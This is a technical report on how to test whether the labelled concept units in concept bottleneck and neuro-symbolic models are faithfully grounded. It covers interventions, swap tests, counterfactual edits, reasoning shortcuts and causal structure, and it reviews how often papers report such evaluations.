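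They conclude that the models infer features from the species. A model that only reported the usual features of a blue jay would score 0% in both columns, and none of the models did. The standard models often reported the old feature, which supports the conclusion, but some errors may come from the generated images looking unfamiliar. The 33 species were those that a separate classifier always recognised in generated images, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

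The benchmark gives a unit's output after the substitution, but the matrix requires the change in that output. Generating an ordinary blue jay from the same starting point, as an unedited control, would show whether the "yellow crown" score rose at all, even if it stayed below the threshold for "present".

Models trained on images and captions, which many newer concept bottlenecks use to recognise concepts without human labels, have a milder form of the problem. When asked to choose among the possible values of a feature, they chose the removed value in 18% to 27% of the images, compared with 9% for random guessing.

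### Effects through a unit and round it

Suppose that painting a brown wing red changes both the "red wing" unit and the output, as it should. The output might have changed because of the unit, or because the unlabelled side channel also detected the new colour. Koh and colleagues raised this concern in 2020, noting that the side channel might also be using the concept.

An experimenter can separate the two routes by combining the edit with an intervention on the unit. Let x be the original input and x′ the edited one. Then

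- total effect = F(x′) − F(x)
- effect through unit j = [output for x with z_j set to z_j(x′)] − F(x)
- effect round unit j = [output for x′ with z_j held at z_j(x)] − F(x).

The second line is a swap test whose donor is an edited copy of the same input, so the two should differ only in the edited concept. The third line lets the edit affect everything except the unit.

For example, suppose a linear head scores the red-winged species as 2z + 6r, where z is the "red wing" unit and r is a side channel that also detects red wings.

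| Run | z | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, brown wing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited, red wing | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Original, with the unit's new value | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Edited, with the unit held at its old value | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The total effect is 8, of which 2 passes through the unit that should explain it and 6 bypasses that unit. The encoder would still score perfectly on a matrix of edits and units, and the output still responds correctly.

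An effect that bypasses one labelled unit can also pass through others, such as a "red tail" unit that wrongly responds to the wing. Holding all the labelled units at their original values isolates the side channel's effect.

The same method can trace an unwanted effect. When the experimenter changes the background behind a brown-winged bird from land to water, the misgrounded classifier's output switches to a red-winged species. If they also hold the "red wing" unit at its original value, the output does not change, which shows that the background influences the prediction through that unit.

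In a non-linear head, the effects through the two routes need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the head predicts a red-winged species whenever either z or r is 1. Painting a brown wing red changes the prediction through either route alone. Painting a red wing brown changes it only if both routes change, so each route on its own appears to have no effect. The experimenter should therefore edit in both directions and report all the effects, instead of a single percentage for how much passes through the unit. Like ablation, holding a unit fixed can also give the head a combination it never received in training, such as a "red wing" score of 0 with a side channel that indicates red.

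## How often papers report these tests

There seems to be no published count of how many papers on labelled units report any of these tests. The best starting point for one is the survey by Knab and colleagues. It classifies more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models by nine features, including data type, concept source and training method, but none of the nine covers which interventions a paper reports. Knab and colleagues also describe a smaller survey by Chunjiang Wang and others (2026), which covers 36 works and has interventions and evaluation among its four themes. If a count exists, it is most likely in that smaller survey.

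The nearest figures come from reviews of explainable AI in general, and they measure other things.

### Counts from explainable AI in general

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining models, published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About one in three supported its method only with anecdotal evidence (individual examples that look convincing). About one in five included an evaluation with users.

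Nauta and colleagues argue that anecdotes are unreliable because authors can pick the examples that look best, and because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. They cite work in which maps of the pixels that supposedly drove a decision closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the outline of a bird for the model's reasoning.

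We can infer little from these figures about how often papers report interventions on labelled units. The review only covers papers up to the year Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models. The two thirds of papers that went beyond anecdotes may have reported measurements unrelated to the labels, such as the length of an explanation.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted only tests on people, but in a much larger collection of 18,254 papers on explainable AI from a literature database. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms that suggest an evaluation with people, read the 253 papers that matched, and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 (54%) had tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the whole collection.

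The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study" would have counted as having no evaluation with people. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But Nauta and colleagues found a rate of one in five, nearly thirty times higher. Their sample contained only leading-conference papers that introduced a method, which may explain some of the gap, but the search terms probably contributed too. Smaller reviews that Suh and colleagues cite also vary widely. One found no tests with people in 23 workshop papers, and another found them in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning.

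A more solid result is that almost half (109) of the 237 papers whose titles or abstracts did contain the search terms reported no evaluation with people. Suh and colleagues list several reasons. Some papers compared their explanations with human labels instead, much as concept accuracy does. Others claimed their method was explainable by design and so needed no such test.

The second reason applies directly to designed units and has some basis. Nauta and colleagues say that in a model of this kind, the explanation and the model are the same thing. This is true of the numbers a user sees, because the head receives those same numbers, but not of the words attached to them.

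Tests with people may not reveal a wrong label. Some of the 128 papers simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, and participants could say yes even when a unit is misgrounded, if it is usually right.

### Evaluation practice for concept bottleneck models

Knab and colleagues describe common practice but give no numbers. They write that evaluations mostly measure task accuracy, concept accuracy or the effect of interventions, and seldom examine how these are related. Many papers check whether concept scores match the labels, but fewer ask whether the scores come from the intended part of the input. Researchers have used information measures, interventions and comparisons with prototypes to evaluate leakage and misgrounding, but "no standard evaluation protocol has emerged".

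If this description is right, inserting correct values is probably the most common test, and most papers that run any test examine only the head. Knab and colleagues also find that user studies are scarce. The existing ones often test whether people find the concept names meaningful, which evaluates the wording of a label rather than the unit behind it. Papers that claim explanations help people find faults in a model often use simulated people.

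### Three papers that report corrections

Anyone counting would also have to decide what qualifies as reporting a test. This matters for three papers from the survey's 2025 list, which all use annotated concepts and describe concept interventions. A yes-or-no count would treat them alike.

| | What the experimenter inserts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeCoDe | High or low percentiles, for concepts the model got wrong | Illustrated examples |
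| Semi-supervised model | True values for 10% to 100% of the concepts | An accuracy curve, and examples |
| Similarity model for X-rays | Zero, for concepts that a medical student judged absent | Change in one accuracy score |

*DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether to classify an image on its own, consult a person or leave the decision to the person. The researchers write that small changes to the concepts can greatly change the output, and support this with pictures of individual cases. Such cases would be easy to find even if corrections rarely worked. The underlying model misclassifies about 1,100 (19%) of 5,794 test photographs of birds, so if correcting the concepts fixed only 1% of these errors, there would be about 11 successes to choose from.

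A measured curve would have been especially useful for DeCoDe because the model has a side channel: it adds a score computed from an unlabelled vector to the score computed from the labelled concepts. On a dataset of face photographs, it predicts the concepts with 91% accuracy but identifies the right class, out of 256, only 35% of the time. If each of the six concepts is either present or absent, they have only 64 combinations, so even perfect concept values could not identify the class by themselves. A curve on this dataset would have shown how much correcting the concepts improves class accuracy when the model also needs other information to identify the class.

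He and colleagues add a training penalty on the difference between the prediction from the concepts alone and the full prediction, to discourage the side channel from changing the answer. Randomising each path in turn could show how well the penalty worked.

*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a full correction curve, in which accuracy rises steadily as more concepts are corrected and ends close to that of a standard bottleneck and a concept embedding model. The paper takes the rise as a sign that the model has learned the concept information and is interpretable. On the bird data, the similar final accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the species-level labels almost guarantee it. The paper also shows examples that it describes as successful. These do no harm alongside the curve, which also covers the failures.

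*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measured corrections made by a person. Its model compares each part of a chest X-ray with stored examples of 14 concepts and predicts the disease from the similarities. A medical student rejected concepts that the model had detected but that were absent from the X-ray. The model set all similarities for a rejected concept to zero. These corrections were made only on X-rays where the probabilities of the two leading diagnoses differed by less than 0.3.

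The student could also draw boxes on the image to tell the model where to look. The table shows the macro F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class the same weight.

| Who intervened | Kind of intervention | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 94.4 |
| Person without medical training | Boxes | 94.5 |
| Medical student | Boxes | 94.7 |
| Medical student | Rejected concepts | 95.1 |
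| Medical student | Both | 94.9 |
| Dataset's own annotations | Boxes | 94.9 |

Rejecting concepts helped most, but the gain was 0.7 points, measured with one student and reported without a margin of error. Doing both helped less than rejecting concepts alone. A possible reason, which Huy and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, is that a box around an important region can strengthen a wrong concept that the model detects there, but with differences this small, chance is an equally good explanation.

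Another limitation is that Huy and colleagues let users reject concepts but not add them, because choosing a suitable value for every stored example would be too much work. The results therefore show what happens when a false "present" is removed, but not whether the head responds properly when a missed concept is added. Because the student worked only on undecided cases, where a small change can alter the diagnosis, the results are also weak evidence of how much the head relies on the concepts when it is confident.

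Another experiment in the same paper comes close to an ablation. A doctor inspected the 1,400 stored examples, and the researchers removed the 14 that seemed irrelevant. The score fell from 94.4 to 94.0, but the model's explanations for tuberculosis improved by another measure, with the point of greatest similarity falling inside the annotated area in 79.5% of cases, up from 60.9%. Huy and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may explain the original model's slightly better score.

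This reading is sensible, though removing 14 randomly chosen examples would have been a useful comparison. Whether the experiment counts as an ablation is debatable. The doctor removed a few suspicious examples from across the model without removing any concept completely, so the result does not show how much the diagnosis depends on any one concept.

Three papers are far too few to estimate how often researchers run each test, or to compare models with annotated concepts to models without them. They do show that a count should distinguish measured results from examples, note whether the experimenter changed values in both directions, and list each test separately. The main texts of the papers by He and colleagues and by Huy and colleagues report no wrong-value curve, swap test, counterfactual edit or random-concept control.

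### Where the true values would come from

The most obvious reason a paper might leave out corrections is a shortage of true concept values. Many recent models learn their concepts without human labels. A language model generates a list of concepts, and a vision-language model, trained on images and captions, scores how well each concept fits an image.

The table in Knab and colleagues' survey records how each model learned to detect its concepts, which makes it possible to follow this change. The tally below is this report's own and covers only concept bottleneck models, leaving out the five works dated 2026. The table lists 49 works from 2025, one fewer than the survey's chart of papers per year.

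| Year | Works | Ground-truth labels, at least in part | Vision-language model only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 21 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| 2024 | 33 | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| 2025 | 49 | 16 | 23 | 10 |

The share of works that used ground-truth labels fell from 57% in the first four years to 45% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of such works rose by one while the total rose by 16, so nearly all the growth came from models that get their concepts in other ways.

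The column describes training, which doesn't strictly limit testing. A researcher can train a model without labels on a dataset that has them, then use the labels only for corrections. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) says these interventions are possible for datasets with concept annotations, such as the standard sets of birds and animals. On the harder bird photographs, correcting 20 concepts raised the accuracy of one of its models from 91% to 96%. But when a language model generates a new list of concepts, the existing annotations may not match it.

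Another language model can replace the annotator. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), ChatGPT supplied concept labels for restaurant reviews. For one review, the paper's model got "waiting time" and "waiting area" wrong, and inserting ChatGPT's values corrected the prediction. A person then corrected a concept that ChatGPT had mislabelled.

This solution is weaker if ChatGPT's labels also trained the encoder, because the unit may have learned ChatGPT's mistakes, which ChatGPT would not correct. The problem is worst when a vision-language model computes the unit directly. If the "red wing" score is that model's own rating of how well the words fit the photograph, using the same model as the oracle would replace the score with itself, and the curve would be flat however wrong the score was.

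The true value may also be hard to define. In the restaurant data, 6,933 of the 8,113 labels for "waiting time" are "unknown" because most reviews do not mention it. Correcting this concept would usually mean setting it to "unknown", which tests something different from setting it to "good" or "bad".

Labelling a small sample by hand would avoid most of these problems. Correcting ten concepts on 200 images would take 2,000 judgements, which is little work compared with annotating a training set.

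### Tests that need no labels

Missing labels cannot explain why a paper would leave out the other tests, because most of them do not require any.

| Test | Concept labels for the test inputs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | Yes | A suitable value for "present" and "absent" |
| Opposite of the model's own value | No | The same |
| Ablation | No | A replacement value, and random removals for comparison |
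| Swap between inputs with the same concept | Yes, to find the pairs | None |
| Counterfactual edit | No | Edited inputs, and a check on the edits |
| Random-concept control | No | A new head, trained on the random concepts |

Reversing the model's own value is similar to the wrong-value test, except that it corrects the value wherever the model was wrong. The experimenter can record how the output changes without knowing whether the original value was right.

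Of the tests in the table that need no labels, only counterfactual edits are demanding to run. The others mostly involve rerunning the head on changed units or training a new one, so something other than difficulty or a lack of labels must explain why papers omit them. One reason may be habit, since Koh and colleagues introduced these models with correction curves, and later papers had to compare their designs with the earlier ones.

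Another possible cause is that researchers often present interventions as a feature of the model. Knab and colleagues list the ability to correct a concept as a main advantage of the design, He and colleagues say that it makes their system controllable, and Huy and colleagues report their results under the benefits of interactivity. Corrections that raise accuracy support such claims. Setting a concept to a wrong value normally lowers accuracy, and an ablation can reveal that the concepts hardly matter, so neither test helps promote the model. This explanation would fit DeCoDe, where giving the head another image's concepts would take little extra work and would show whether a prediction with a side channel needs its concepts at all.

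## What remains uncertain after a model passes

A latent variable can pass a careful set of tests and still not mean what its label says. The clearest cases come from *neuro-symbolic* models, in which a neural encoder computes named units and a logical rule computes the output from them. Because concept labels are expensive, designers often train these models on final answers alone and expect the rule to make each unit represent the concept it is named after.

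### Rules that fit several meanings

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can fail. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of meanings to units that still produces the right answers under the rule. Suppose a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A model that confuses pedestrians with red lights will still stop whenever it should. But if its encoder is moved to an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

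We can check every test in a smaller case. Two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the output is the exclusive-or of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The head applies this rule to two units, "first digit" and "second digit". Here are three of the encoders that always give the right answer.

| Digits shown | Intended units | Both units flipped | Answer stored in one unit | Right answer |
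|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

If the four pairs of digits are equally common, the tests give these results:

| Test | Intended | Both flipped | Answer in one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no intervention | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right answers, first unit set to 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
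| First unit copied from another input: outputs that fit the rule | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| First digit edited: size of change in first and second unit | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Right answers, first unit set to its true value | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Right answers, both units set to their true values | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Ablation, swaps and edits all expose the encoder that stores the answer in one unit, but none of them distinguishes the flipped encoder from the intended one. They compare the model's own values with one another, and the flipped code is internally consistent. Only a comparison with the true digits reveals the flip. Concept accuracy reveals it immediately, as does the direction of the change after an edit. A correction curve also reveals it, but only if the experimenter reports the middle of the curve, because accuracy falls from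 100% to 0% after one correction and returns to 100% after the second.

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts that a task allows. Let α be a map from the true concepts c to the values that the units take, and let β be the rule. The number of shortcuts is

(number of maps α with β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data) − 1,

where the 1 stands for the intended map. For the exclusive-or, 16 of the 256 possible maps give the right answers, so there are 15 shortcuts. If the encoder has to read each image separately, only the double flip remains, and one labelled image is enough to rule it out. If the rule is the sum of the digits instead, separate reading leaves no shortcut at all, because a sum of 0 requires two zeros and a sum of 2 requires two ones.

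Training on answers alone is guaranteed to recover the intended meaning under these conditions:

- Each input determines its concepts, and the concepts determine the answer.
- The number of shortcuts is zero.
- The head is never as confident when the encoder hedges between two sets of concepts with different answers as it is for the better of the two.
- The model fits the answers as well as possible, with unlimited data.

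The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training. The training data also affect how many incorrect readings of the digits would still give correct sums. If the data contain only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a model could read the four digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4 and still get both sums right.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show how much the rule matters. They gave a neuro-symbolic model the correct rule and trained it on pairs of handwritten digits. When the answer was the sum, which allows no shortcuts for an encoder that reads each digit separately, the model scored 0.98 on answers and 0.99 on digits (F1 scores, maximum 1). When the answer was only whether the sum was odd or even, it scored 0.99 on answers but 0.43 on digits.

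A head that learns its own rule allows many more shortcuts. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned head. They accept units in a different order or code when the head is learned, as long as it reverses the change, so the double flip counts as the intended meaning. This standard is reasonable for unnamed units that users identify later, but too lenient for a designed unit, whose label already specifies what a 1 stands for.

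Training on true labels for every concept prevents these shortcuts in the encoder, but the head can still learn the wrong rule if some concepts nearly always occur together.

### Changing a unit and changing the world

Ordinary concept bottleneck models treat concepts as independent, which Sinha and Zhang list as one of the models' main limitations. Correcting even one concept can therefore produce a description of an impossible bird, with "red wing" and "brown wing" both set to 1.

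One remedy is to let a correction change related units, as in the model of Marcou and colleagues. The stochastic concept bottleneck model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) learns how the units' logits vary together, as a multivariate normal distribution. When a user sets logit 1 to v, the expected value of logit 2 becomes

μ_2 + (Σ_12 / Σ_11)(v − μ_1),

where μ_1 and μ_2 are the original predictions, Σ_11 is the variance of logit 1 and Σ_12 is its covariance with logit 2. Suppose that "red wing" and "red tail" both start at −1, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Setting "red wing" to 3 moves "red tail" to −1 + 0.8 × 4 = 2.2, which raises its probability from 27% to 90%.

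When a user corrects the model's reading of a bird's wing, it is sensible to update the reading of the tail as well. An encoder that misread one may have misread the other, so the correction is evidence about both. But the same formula would also update the wing after a correction to the tail, because a covariance does not distinguish cause from effect. The formula predicts what else is probably true of this bird, which may differ from what would happen if somebody painted its wing.

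Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that heating a piece of metal changes its colour, but painting it does not change its temperature. A *causally structured* bottleneck, such as the one De Felice and colleagues (2025) propose, can represent this difference because it arranges the concepts in a graph with arrows from causes to effects and computes each concept from its causes. Setting "temperature" then changes "colour", but setting "colour" does not change "temperature".

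The model follows whatever graph it has, including a wrong one. Measure temperature T and redness R on scales with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that their correlation is 0.8. Two causal models fit these data equally well if the noise is normally distributed:

| Graph | Equation | Average temperature after setting redness to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature causes redness | R = 0.8T + noise | 0 |
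| Redness causes temperature | T = 0.8R + noise | 1.6 |

A network built on the second graph would raise its "temperature" unit by 1.6 after the intervention. It would get a perfect score on a swap test that used the same graph as its standard, although painting metal red does not heat it. The test compares the network with the designer's causal model, so it cannot show that the causal model is true. Checking the causal model requires painting some metal and measuring its temperature, or already knowing the result.

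A model's units can each match their concepts while its graph misses how one concept affects another. Marconato, Passerini and Teso describe a model with accurate "temperature" and "colour" units but no arrow between them. Heating a piece of metal and encoding a new photograph of it changes both units, but raising the "temperature" unit inside the model changes only that one. The researchers require both interventions to give the same result before the model's graph counts as a causal abstraction of the person's graph. An ordinary concept bottleneck has no arrows between its units, so the results will differ whenever one of its concepts causes another.

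An experimenter can check whether a unit means what its label says by comparing the effects of editing the input with the effects of making the matching change to the unit. In rendered scenes, though, the drawing software determines the effects of a change such as heating, so a match shows only that the model is consistent with the programmers' assumptions.

### Combinations that nobody tested

Two units can each behave correctly and still fail together. Suppose that a knee's arthritis grade should rise by 1 for bone spurs and by 1 for a narrowed joint space, so that a knee with both gets a 2. A head computes

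grade = z_1 + z_2 − 2 z_1 z_2.

For a healthy knee, setting either unit to 1 raises the grade to 1, as it should. Setting both to 1 gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the head grades the worst knee as healthy. An experimenter who changed only one unit at a time on healthy knees would miss this fault.

A linear head cannot fail in this way, because each unit adds the same amount to the score whatever the values of the others. For other heads, there are too many combinations to test them all. The 112 yes-or-no concepts in the bird data allow 6,216 pairs and more than 10^33 full combinations. If 300 randomly chosen combinations all pass, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but only among combinations drawn in the same way, and the sample could easily miss a rare, dangerous one.

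Bortolotti and colleagues measured the effect of a gap in the training data. They trained a concept bottleneck model to tell whether the sum of two digits was odd, but left out every pair with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They also tested the head alone by giving it the true digits, as at the right-hand end of a correction curve. The table shows F1 scores for the kinds of pairs used in training and for the missing kind.

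| Extra training | Answers, familiar pairs | Answers, missing pairs | Head with true digits, familiar pairs | Head with true digits, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Head trained on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Encoder trained on true digits | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

In the third row, a correction test on familiar pairs alone would have looked good, with a score of 0.88, but the same test scored 0.31 on the missing pairs. Training both parts on true digits restored the answers, but the head's own score on the missing pairs remained lower and varied widely between runs (0.69 ± 0.27).

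A simple mechanism could explain the near-zero scores in the first two rows. The encoder could record only whether each digit is odd, as 1 or 0, and the head could subtract the second value from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two odd or two even digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. The missing pairs give −1, a value the head never received in training.

Individual inputs can also fall outside the tested range. Marconato, Passerini and Teso discuss an experiment in which a model learned the shape and size of a figure that always appeared in the centre of the image. When the figure moved towards the corners, the shape and size units also carried information about its position, which tests on centred figures could not have revealed.

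### When people disagree about the label

All these tests assume that somebody knows whether the wing is red. Suppose two annotators label 100 birds and disagree on 10, whose wings the first calls red and the second calls rust-brown. A unit that matches the first annotator exactly is 100% accurate by the first annotator's labels and 90% accurate by the second's. More testing cannot settle which figure is right, because the annotators disagree about which colors count as red.

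Knab and colleagues separate *concept semantics*, the choice of concepts and what they mean, from *concept grounding*, how a model detects them. Interventions test the grounding once someone has fixed the semantics. The bird data's majority vote fixes the semantics by treating disagreement among annotators as error. That makes sense when an annotator has overlooked a wing, but less so when annotators mean different things by "red".

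Marconato, Passerini and Teso instead define meaning relative to a particular person. A colour-blind observer may not distinguish two colours that differ physically, and a doctor and a patient need different concepts for the same diagnosis. On this view, labels from a public dataset may not match the concepts of the person who reads the explanation. Marconato et al. do not require a perfect match, since people communicate well enough without agreeing on the exact meaning of every word. The match also matters only for the concepts and values that appear in the explanations. For example, explaining how a model sorts apples by ripeness requires a match on "red" but not on "blue".

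This approach is better for vague words, provided the experimenter reports whose definition the test used. Editing one wing in steps from brown to scarlet would show where the unit switches from "absent" to "present". Each user could then compare that point with their own use of "red", which they cannot do with a single accuracy figure.

### A formal definition of alignment

Marconato, Passerini and Teso turn this idea into a definition that separates two requirements. A set of units is *aligned* with a person's concepts if each unit can be written as

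z_j = μ_j(c_π(j), n_j),

where π(j) picks out one concept for unit j, n_j is independent noise and μ_j is a function that satisfies two conditions:

- **Isolation.** While concept π(j) stays fixed, forced changes to any other property leave z_j unchanged.
- **Monotonicity.** As concept π(j) increases, the average value of z_j always rises or always falls.

The names of the conditions are this report's own. The first is equivalent to disentanglement, and both the misgrounded and the leaky bird classifiers fail it. The second matters because a unit could depend on one concept alone and still put that concept's values out of order. A "size" unit that gave 3 for small, 1 for medium and 2 for large would satisfy isolation, but a person could not predict how it would respond to a change in size.

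| Test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Edit other properties and hold the concept fixed | Isolation, for the properties edited |
| Edit the concept through several values | Monotonicity, over the range tested |
| Swap between inputs with the same concept | Isolation, but only against differences that the head uses |
| Swap between inputs with different concepts | Neither condition separately, because the output also depends on the head |
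| Insert true or false values, or ablate the unit | Neither condition, because both tests overwrite what the encoder computed |

The definition leaves out the head, so an aligned unit can still be bypassed. It also accepts the double flip, in which each unit falls steadily from 1 to 0 as its digit rises from 0 to 1. The definition describes a person who can change the digits and watch the units, and who would soon work out the code, but a user who reads "first digit: 1" on a screen can't do this. For a designed unit, the second condition should therefore require the value to move in the direction the label implies.

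Marconato, Passerini and Teso extend the definition to blocks of concepts that belong together, such as the two coordinates of a position. Units may mix concepts within a block but not across blocks, and the mixing must be reversible and simple enough for a person to follow. How simple it must be depends on the person, so they suggest user studies. They also point out that existing measures of alignment do not suit concepts that depend on one another, as concepts usually do outside artificial data.
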